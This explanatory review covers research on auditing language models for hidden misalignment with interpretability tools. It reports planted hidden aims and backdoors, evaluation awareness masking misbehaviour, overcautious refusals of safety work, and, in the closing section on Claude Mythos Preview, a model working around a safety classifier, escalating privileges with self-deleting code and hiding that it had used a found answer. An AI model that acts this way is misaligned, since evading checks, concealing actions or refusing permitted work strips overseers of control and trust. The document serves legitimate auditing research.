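Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. Reward models have biases, which a language model can learn to exploit. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an extreme version of this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku by training it to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew users would not want it.

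They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases, such as reward models preferring recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it on chats in which the assistant exploited 47 of the biases. The model also exploited the other five, although it had only read about them, which suggests it had learned a general aim rather than just 47 separate habits. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it kept its motive secret when asked.

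### What the four teams found

Two teams could use SAE features and soon came across some related to reward-model bias, which led them to the hidden aim. Another team had no SAE features but could search the training data and sample from the model without restrictions, including by writing the start of its reply. The team made the model begin with a supposedly hidden scratchpad and the words "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and the model's continuation revealed the aim. The remaining team could only question the model through an API, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

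Questioning the model from outside was not enough in this game, but auditors could succeed without interpretability. Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, since the teams also differed in skill and luck.

The researchers then compared eight techniques while knowing what the hidden behaviour was, so the results are weaker evidence of what an auditor would find than those of the blind game. Analysing SAE features and analysing the training data worked best. But a keyword search of the data works only if the auditor already has a suspicion, since someone who has never thought of reward models would not search for them. Some black-box techniques also looked promising, such as having the model write as a character other than the assistant. The model has the same knowledge in that role but has not learned to keep it secret there.

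### What the attribution graphs added

Lindsey and colleagues also knew the model's hidden aim when they drew its attribution graphs, so their study tests whether circuit tracing can explain such an aim, not whether it can discover one. They trained a CLT with 10 million features on pretraining text that included the made-up documents but no chats.

One feature responded in this text almost only to the biases and the fictional study that described them. Yet it was active in all 100 short chats the researchers tried, whatever the topic. When they removed the chat format, it was active on only one of the 100 messages. That message asked for a poem, and one of the biases is about poetry. Five other features that seemed related to the biases were active in 19–100% of the chats, but in at most 3% of the same messages without the chat format.

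An auditor could have learned this much from a list of active features. But a feature that is active in every chat cannot by itself explain why the model misbehaves in only some of them. To see what the features contributed, the researchers traced three biased answers.

When asked for a one-line poem, the model usually added a second rhyme about having written it. In the graph, features for the chat format and for AI activated the bias features. The bias features combined with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

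When asked for the top law schools, the model listed five and then changed the subject. In 42% of 50 samples it told the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% it encouraged the user to vote. The graph contained the same bias features, combined with features for law. Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%. The extra rhyme and the advice to call 911 were among the five biases that the model had never been trained to exploit, so in these graphs one group of features produces behaviour that the training had not directly taught.

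In the remaining example, the user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, and the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly, and most of the support came from features for things like herbs, which promoted "chocolate" directly. Training had apparently also created a habit of recommending chocolate whenever food came up. An auditor who saw only that the bias features were active might have attributed the whole answer to the hidden aim. A developer who removed that aim would still have to check whether the chocolate habit remained.

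Steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so the weak route had some effect. But as with the shortcut in the Dallas example, this does not show how much the route normally contributes.

### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and a team cannot play the same game again once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor and a much larger set of models. The set has 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with each of 14 hidden behaviours planted in four of them. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

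The four versions differ in how the researchers planted the behaviour and how they then trained the models not to confess it. They planted it either with 3,000 chats that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats, or with 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further on answers with the confessions removed. For half of the models, they also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, with a method called KTO, and these models became harder to expose.

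The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the audited model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model in each of 13 set-ups, or 896 audits per set-up.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
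| Writing as the user with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without a chat format. Prefilling, which one team used in 2025, means writing the start of the model's reply. The helper model writes many varied inputs and collects the results. Without the helper model, these three techniques did no better than chat alone.

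The white-box tools helped with only some models. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and had not used KTO. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The best tools were activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and a form of steering based on prompts that had drawn out confessions. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

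SAEs did help with one model, which expresses scepticism whenever a user discusses specific AI legislation. The auditor found this behaviour in one run out of 16 with chat alone, and in eight when it could follow up SAE features for AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the black-box tools. This model was one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the result may somewhat overstate how much SAEs help.

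SAEs did much better in the 2025 game, perhaps partly because the auditors were people and the hidden aim affected every chat. Many AuditBench behaviours appear only in certain situations, and the SAE tool in AuditBench reports features active on 50 general prompts, which may never trigger those behaviours. The tool also uses a dictionary that Goodfire trained for the ordinary Llama model, so there is no reason to expect it to contain a feature specific to the planted behaviour.

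White-box access may matter more for other flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. None of the tools in AuditBench traces circuits, so the benchmark does not show whether attribution graphs would have helped.

### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Before running full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful clues about the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check made no difference to the audits.

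One reason is that the auditor underused its tools. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model fixes this by generating unusual inputs automatically.

Tools can also distract auditors. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. Auditors who read its transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as auditors with chat alone, and half of those who read them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Auditors with the transcripts found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

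An auditor may fail to guess the hidden behaviour even with a relevant clue. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE tool showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behaviour. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. A person with more experience of how models cheat at programming might have made the connection.

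Part of this gap comes from the auditor and could shrink as auditors improve. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit models with hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. At first they rewarded it for worrying findings or for naming the behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming results or to state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. The trained Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It learned to vary one scenario systematically instead of pressing the model to confess, and its skill carried over to AuditBench's models.

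Rosu and Wang also found that they had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. AuditBench has no such models, so a 58% success rate on it does not measure how often the same auditor would report hidden behaviour in a model that has none. With ten guesses per audit, most of the auditor's guesses are wrong even when it succeeds.

Another way to narrow the gap is to give the auditor evidence that is easier to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Agents with these descriptions did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without seeing its training data. A later section covers the use of this method in audits of released models.

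### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has a version of the model from before the flaw appeared can limit the search to what has changed. Anthropic compares this approach, called model diffing, to the tools programmers use to review the 50 lines that changed in a program instead of all one million.

Neurons suit such a comparison because ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of a model's weights but leaves its layout alone. Each neuron in the new version has an obvious counterpart in the old one, whereas two separately trained SAE dictionaries would first have to be matched. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in this way in three kinds of model organism:

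- models with a backdoor
- models that misbehave broadly after training on one narrow bad task, which researchers call emergent misalignment
- models that have picked up a trait from another model's outputs, although those outputs seem unrelated to it (subliminal learning)

They identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and used the comparison to build audit methods that work from the weights. These methods helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so a description of a neuron in the original model should still be useful to auditors after fine-tuning.

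The same study includes a case closer to an ordinary audit. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and Shone and Dunlap examined public models that others had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This flaw matters in practice and nobody planted it for auditors to find, although it still comes from a narrow round of fine-tuning.

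An outside auditor may not have the earlier version of a commercial model. Even a developer who has it must examine many more differences if the flaw emerged gradually throughout training, because nearly everything else the model learned will have changed too.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

A flaw planted by fine-tuning is narrow and recent, which can make it easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after narrow fine-tuning. The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the difference in activations still revealed what the fine-tuning was about. A flaw that developed slowly, along with everything else the model learned, might not leave such a clear trace.

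Several of the successes above probably depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. Text completion with a helper model found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits where the researchers had used documents but not KTO. These models had been trained on raw text that described their flaw, so asking them to continue raw text is a good way to recover the description. When asked to write as the user, the model that favours Anthropic researchers produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training chats. The CLT for the 2025 model had been trained on the documents that explained the biases, whereas a natural flaw would not usually come with a written description.

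Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* that having a language model read the training data can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents, but is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the whole dataset. They mention cases in which a model trained on another model's answers picked up that model's unwanted traits even after researchers had removed the documents that plainly showed them.

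In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find than accidental ones, which a model might reveal when questioned. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained their model to conceal its aim, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained theirs to resist the kinds of questions an auditor would ask.

Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than models with more diffuse flaws, so they varied the training, since nobody knows which version most resembles a future model. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents without KTO, but 22.2% on models trained on chats with KTO. On the chat-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. A developer who had tested only the easier group would have been far too confident in the tools.

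The model in the 2025 auditing game also exploited biases it had never been trained to exploit, which partly answers the criticism that planted behaviours are too narrow. Its flaw was broader than the examples used to plant it, as one would expect of an aim that arose naturally. But the aim still came from training documents that described it explicitly.

A high score on planted flaws is only weak evidence that a method would find natural ones. A low score is more informative if the planted flaws were narrow and recent, which makes them easier to find, but less informative if the model had been trained to defeat that kind of method.

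AuditBench also has no way to score the discovery of a flaw that was not planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the odd habits that Llama already had. An auditor that reported one of these may have found a real problem, but the audit still counted as a failure unless another of its ten guesses matched the planted behaviour.

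## Features and attribution graphs in the release audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6

When a developer examines a model it is about to release, nobody knows what the auditor should find, whereas in an auditing game somebody does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes what the company believes was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release. That audit used SAE features and steering but no attribution graphs. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, used attribution graphs as well.

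### A perfect score on tests the model recognised

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on 100 "honeypots", artificial scenarios in which an AI agent could gain something by misbehaving. In one such scenario, a company will replace the model with another system unless quarterly revenue reaches $12 million, and the records show $11.8 million. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on none, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

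Models that say they are in a test rarely do harm, so the perfect score might only show how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Researchers could discard the responses that mention a test and score the rest, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked how far anyone can trust the other 80% of results when a model mentions the test in 20%. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios from Sonnet 4.5's training, which could separately have improved its score.

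### Finding features for fakes and fiction

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a partly trained Sonnet 4.5. They compared each feature's average activation in an early version of the model and in the final one. On the honeypots, the feature whose activation grew most was one for fake or suspicious content. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and AI safety discussions were also among the ten with the most growth on one or more tests of misbehaviour. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase.

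The same top-ten lists included features for word fragments, sexual role-play and colons in structured data, so the researchers still had to decide which of the candidates from the comparison mattered. They labelled the four test-related features by hand. Features for harmful, mystical-sounding AI characters and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs had become less active, which suggests that some of the improvement in behaviour was real.

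A method that needs no SAE gave similar evidence. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between two models by choosing each token with the scores

z = z_new + α (z_new − z_old)

If a token's logit is 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, setting α to 1 raises the logit to 4. With Sonnet 4 as the old model and Sonnet 4.5 as the new one, the exaggerated model mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its response. In one example, it mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 had not.

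### Suppressing the recognition

The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent the model recognizing that it is being tested. Ten were SAE features, including the four above. The other four were contrastive vectors, each the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered Sonnet 4.5 away from one direction at a time, at every token, and adjusted the strength by hand to get a large effect without making the model incoherent.

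Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. With some of them suppressed, it also began to misbehave:

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, highest rate with steering | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
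| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In one honeypot scenario, an AI assistant has leaked its company's techniques and can delete the evidence during a maintenance window, when the system keeps no log. Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete it and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a contrastive vector that distinguishes testing from conversation, the model deleted the files. This suggests that it had recognised the test without saying so, and that it refused partly for this reason. But the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when models misbehave in these scenarios without steering, so the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

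The researchers also steered the model during longer conversations run by an AI auditor. When they suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "Do Not Use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Most of the added misbehaviour was similar, in that the model went along with harmful instructions or a leading scenario rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own.

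### What the 8% figure means

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved on the honeypots, so an arbitrary disturbance of equal strength would probably not have had the same effect. However, these controls matched only the SAE features. The contrastive vectors varied in strength, and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that a vector from a single contrastive pair worked best. The highest figure therefore seems to have had no control of equal strength.

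The directions might also represent something besides recognition of a test. If one of them partly represented ethical behaviour, suppressing it would make the model behave worse whether or not it had recognised the test. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because neither the contrastive prompts nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct. Google DeepMind agrees that this probably did not happen here but says it is important to check for.

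The researchers also tested the features without steering. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining responses, the activations of the four features distinguished good behaviour from bad slightly better than chance. The features may therefore matter in natural behaviour too, but they explain only a small part of it.

The experiment suggests that Sonnet 4.5 scored well on the honeypots partly because it recognised them as tests. The 8% misbehaviour rate is the highest result from 14 directions, on contrived scenarios, in a model with altered activations, so it does not show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. With only 100 prompts, the measured rate is also consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The figure could also be too low, since steering did not remove every sign that the model recognised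 the test.

Sonnet 4.5 probably improved on Sonnet 4. The difference between eight or nine failures in 100 and 11 is too small to establish this, but on research sabotage the steered Sonnet 4.5 failed a few per cent of the time, while Sonnet 4 failed more than 40% of the time. Sonnet 4's failure rates might have been even higher if the researchers had also steered it to suppress its recognition of tests.

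Outside readers disagreed about how much of the improvement was real. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that test recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Alexa Pan thought that test recognition meaningfully improved the model's apparent behaviour. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to this kind of worry by saying that the model had also improved on tests it could not have told apart from ordinary use. Anthropic became more cautious in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the card, which omits full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because the company did not trust them to represent real behaviour.

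Google DeepMind and Anthropic also disagree about why recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Google DeepMind describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic found no evidence that the model wanted to fool its evaluators, and suggests that recognising a test might only remind it of its ethical principles. The steering results fit either explanation. Anthropic says it does not understand the mechanism and that circuit-finding methods might help explain it.

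Google DeepMind saw the case as evidence for simple methods, because years of work on SAEs had not produced a better direction than one pair of prompts. The SAE was more useful earlier in the audit, when it showed that features related to fakes and fiction had grown during training. But the model's remarks about tests had already given the researchers reason to look.

### A tool result of 492 reported as 491

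For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles as practical tools for investigating particular behaviours. The oracles, covered in a later section, describe a model's activations in words. The researchers built the graphs with weakly causal crosscoders, which are dictionaries related to the cross-layer transcoder, and report using a graph in two investigations.

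One investigation began when automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's output. In the example the researchers traced, the model asked a tool to solve a maths problem. The tool returned 492, but the right answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. SAE features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model meant to deceive.

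The graph contained two competing routes to the answer. The model attended both to the tool's result, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active, and to the user's question, where a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active. It had apparently worked out its own answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and it reported that answer instead of the tool's. Anthropic concluded that the wrong report came from this earlier calculation and not from an intention to deceive.

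This is the more useful of the two graphs, because it gave the researchers an explanation that the feature list had not suggested. But Anthropic reports no intervention to confirm it. The obvious test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature on the question and see whether the model then reports 492. A rougher test, which needs no access to the model's activations, would be to pose a problem too hard for the model to solve before calling the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should then report the tool's number correctly.

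The graph shows where 491 came from but not why the model attributed it to the tool, so it does not settle whether the model intended to deceive. A model that did would probably also have taken the number from its own earlier calculation. Anthropic does not report why the attention heads favoured the question over the tool's result.

Other evidence suggests the model noticed the discrepancy afterwards. Features for deception and mistakes were active on the tokens after "491", and an activation oracle described the response there as deceptive. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This method needs only text and gave much the same information as the other two.

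### A wrong answer learned in training

The other graph concerns "answer thrashing", Anthropic's term for how Opus 4.6 sometimes switched back and forth between two answers during training, in apparent distress. On one geometry problem, it repeatedly calculated that the area was 24 and then wrote 48. At one point it wrote "I think a demon has possessed me", and it finally answered 48.

The correct answer was 24, but the training data wrongly listed 48, and training had rewarded the model for giving that answer. Using the attribution graph, the researchers traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle applied to the problem statement described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer was 48. Both results suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer and that this memory competed with its calculation.

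Anthropic already knew the likely cause from its training records, because it had often seen the behaviour on problems with wrong answers in the training data. The graph supported that explanation for one of these problems, but Anthropic again reports no intervention. If the explanation is right, suppressing the "say 48" feature while the model reads the problem should stop it from switching answers. A simpler check would be to change the numbers in the problem, which should make the model much less likely to answer 48 if it had memorised that answer.

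The researchers found SAE features for panic and frustration that were active during some of these episodes. The panic feature was also active on many long chains of thought that showed no sign of distress, so its activity alone does not identify the behaviour.

### Questions answered without a graph

Most of the audit's investigations used simpler tools. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before the user mentioned vodka. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, activation oracles mentioned the language long before the model wrote in it. This shows the model had guessed the user's language early, but it doesn't show which words led to the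 guess.

Opus 4.6 also refused some legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. In one case, an Anthropic user asked it to make test prompts more realistic so that a model could not recognise them as tests. Opus 4.6 refused, saying that this would undermine safety evaluations, although the task was meant to improve them. The researchers wondered whether this explanation was a cover story. They found that features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the prompt, before the model began to answer, and that no new features for concealment appeared where it gave its explanation. They concluded that the model really had mistaken the request for a harmful one.

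Behavioural evidence supported the same conclusion, because rewording the requests often removed the refusals. The absence of concealment features is weaker evidence, since SAE dictionaries are incomplete. On a set of such requests, the Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% and Opus 4.6 refused 14%.

During training, the researchers also monitored features linked to recognising tests. One class of these features was active for reasons related to being tested in about 1 in 1,000 transcripts, often when the model was stuck on a broken or impossible task. In these cases the model usually wrote that it suspected a test, so a text search would have found most of them.

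### Steering Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Opus 4.6 with better controls. This time it used only contrastive vectors, including for the random controls, which it made from sentences about neutral subjects such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. For some of the main vectors, it used prompts from an earlier study by Tim Hua and colleagues. Hua has also trained model organisms that behave differently in tests, which could help show whether steering reveals how a model behaves when it isn't being tested or creates new misbehaviour.

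Steering with one of the four vectors, the one for testing as opposed to conversation, moderately increased misbehaviour in conversations with an AI auditor. The steered model misbehaved more often than an unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in helping users with harmful requests and following harmful instructions from developers. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in the blackmail, research sabotage and framing scenarios. Steering also did not change the model's scores on two biology tasks, so there was no sign that the model was hiding its abilities on them.

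These results are reassuring only if steering stopped the model from recognising the tests. To check, the researchers applied an activation oracle to 50 random tokens in each blackmail transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the oracle's 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common.

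The counting rule could exaggerate how common evaluation awareness was. If an oracle wrongly mentioned evaluations on 5% of tokens, and these errors were independent, about 92% of transcripts would be wrongly counted as aware. To interpret the reported figure, an auditor would need to know how many ordinary conversations the same rule counts as aware.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that steering leaves the model aware that it is being tested and only stops it from saying so. This overstates the result, since unspoken awareness fell too, but the tests still cannot show how the model behaves when it believes a scenario is real. Anthropic suggested that thinking about tests may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse, in which case it would also refuse harmful requests in ordinary use. Mowshowitz pointed out that this should not be hard to test.

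### Could an outsider rely on these audits?

Anthropic chose the cases partly because automated tests, training records or feature monitoring had flagged something odd. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it favours behaviours that are already visible in a transcript or that match a concept on the researchers' list. Anthropic drew graphs for "some transcripts of interest" and does not report how many gave no clear answer. Lindsey and colleagues got no clear answer for most of their prompts, so two published successes are weak evidence of how often the method works in an audit.

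Anthropic's account of these investigations also omits how long they took. Once the dictionaries exist, reading a good graph would fit into even a short release schedule. But tests to confirm the explanation take longer, and both graph cases lack them. Outside testers had little time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days, which Mowshowitz argued allows only limited automated testing.

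Apollo found no serious misalignment in Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned tests so often that Apollo put little weight on the results. Apollo gave no formal assessment and expected that better experiments would take significant time. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considered the frequent mentions less alarming, because artificial tests share wording and components that a model can easily learn to recognise. Even if he is right, the results are still hard to interpret.

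Anthropic responded to Apollo's decision in the system card, saying it wanted to keep working with outside testers on the problem. The revisions Anthropic listed up to 6 March 2026 correct benchmark scores and some wording but do not add to the interpretability investigations.

Outsiders cannot reproduce the graphs without the model's weights and the crosscoders. For the misreported tool result, Anthropic published only a schematic of the graph, without the full graph or a measure of how much of it consisted of error. Outsiders can still test some of the explanations through the API, by changing the maths problem or removing the vodka from the prompt. But the API for Opus 4.6 does not let them write the start of the model's reply, a technique that helped auditors in the games with planted flaws.

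## Reading activations directly in the Claude Mythos audits and the 2026 incident investigations

In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic used attribution graphs to explain individual numbers in a model's answer. An agent working for a day can take more than a thousand actions, far too many to trace this way. For the Claude Mythos models, which first appeared in April 2026, Anthropic has relied more on tools that translate activations into words. These readouts can cover every token of a long transcript, but they do not show how the model computed what they describe.

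### Training a model to describe activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracles on question-and-answer conversations, on classification tasks and on predicting the text around an activation. Adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the results. In one test, the model being examined had learned to play Taboo, leading the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both this goal and the word.

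An oracle can also give a right answer without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion. The oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text alone. In the Taboo game, an oracle might recover the model's hints and guess "tree" from them, as a human player would. This would tell an auditor nothing new, because the auditor can already read the hints. The paper improves the training conversations, uses text the model itself wrote, and gives the oracle activations from several layers and positions at once. It presents these changes as only a partial remedy.

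Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 had the same name but was trained without such question-and-answer data, and Anthropic now calls it an activation verbaliser. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. In an NLA, the verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. According to Anthropic, the two models are trained together and scored on how closely the recovered activation matches the original.

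This favours descriptions that include what matters in the activation, but they can still contain false details that do not spoil the match. Anthropic warns that verbalisers sometimes invent details, and it trusts a description more when the same concept recurs, especially at several token positions.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no second language model. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, begin with the Jacobian, the table of sensitivities that Olah used to make transcoders more faithful. Here the input is the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one, t′. They average this table over positions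 and over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

They then apply the average to the activation they want to read:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last residual stream into logits, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. The average matters because a direction might raise the score of "spider" in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. If it raises that score across many different texts, it probably represents something the model could express with the word "spider".

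Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", and the model wrote out the numbers. In the model's middle layers, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the lens showed only the token the model was about to write.

The lens also worked on two models with planted flaws. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. The basic form of the lens reads only single tokens, and the lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Neel Nanda reports reproducing some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model, in a collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

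The J-lens gives every token position equal weight, so some of the noise comes from positions whose Jacobians are unreliable. In October 2026, Anthropic announced the J++ lens, from a fellowship project led by Kola Ayonrinde. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also computes the Jacobians with a more robust method taken from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. It still uses a single matrix per layer, so an auditor can substitute it directly for the J-lens.

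### What a readout shows, and what only a circuit shows

Neuronpedia introduces the J-lens with the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. If "spider" appears in the lens before the model answers "eight", an auditor learns that the model represented this intermediate step, but not whether it used the step to reach its answer. An attribution graph could show which words of the question activated the spider features and how much those features contributed to "eight". It might also reveal a shortcut, like the direct route from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

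But the auditor has to choose an output token to explain before drawing the graph. A readout doesn't require that choice, so it can reveal a representation that never affects any particular word. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens showed that Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in code it was processing and had identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attempt to hide instructions for the model in outside text. A verbaliser can also describe something for which an SAE has no feature. The auditor still has to test that description by steering or ablation, as with a feature's label.

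### Rule-breaking and concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, combines verbalisers with SAE features and steering. During training, the researchers monitored features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend). They flagged transcripts on which a feature's highest activation was above the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. In one of the remaining cases, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that would reveal how its work would be graded. Researchers can use this kind of threshold to choose which transcripts to examine, but not to estimate how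 often the model misbehaves.

In another case, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a version of the script that would let the user add the setting later. Its written plan did not mention evasion or secrecy, but features for both were active. The verbaliser gave a more innocent account, in which the task required the setting and leaving the choice to the user was "the right call". Anthropic concluded that the features represented getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. An auditor with only the features could easily have inferred that the model held that belief.

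The evidence of concealment is stronger in a case where the model lacked permission to edit some files. It put code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean. During the clean-up, features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser described a "cleanup to avoid detection". The written explanation and the internal evidence pointed to different motives. However, the model had also called its method "sneaky" in writing, so its text also contained a warning sign.

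In another case, the model accidentally found the answer to its task in a database and used it without saying so. Its written reasoning, which said that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight", was enough to expose the cover-up. The features were useful mainly for showing the order of events. None of the concerning features was active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, which supports the view that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared.

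These hand-picked cases came from early versions of the model, and Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final one.

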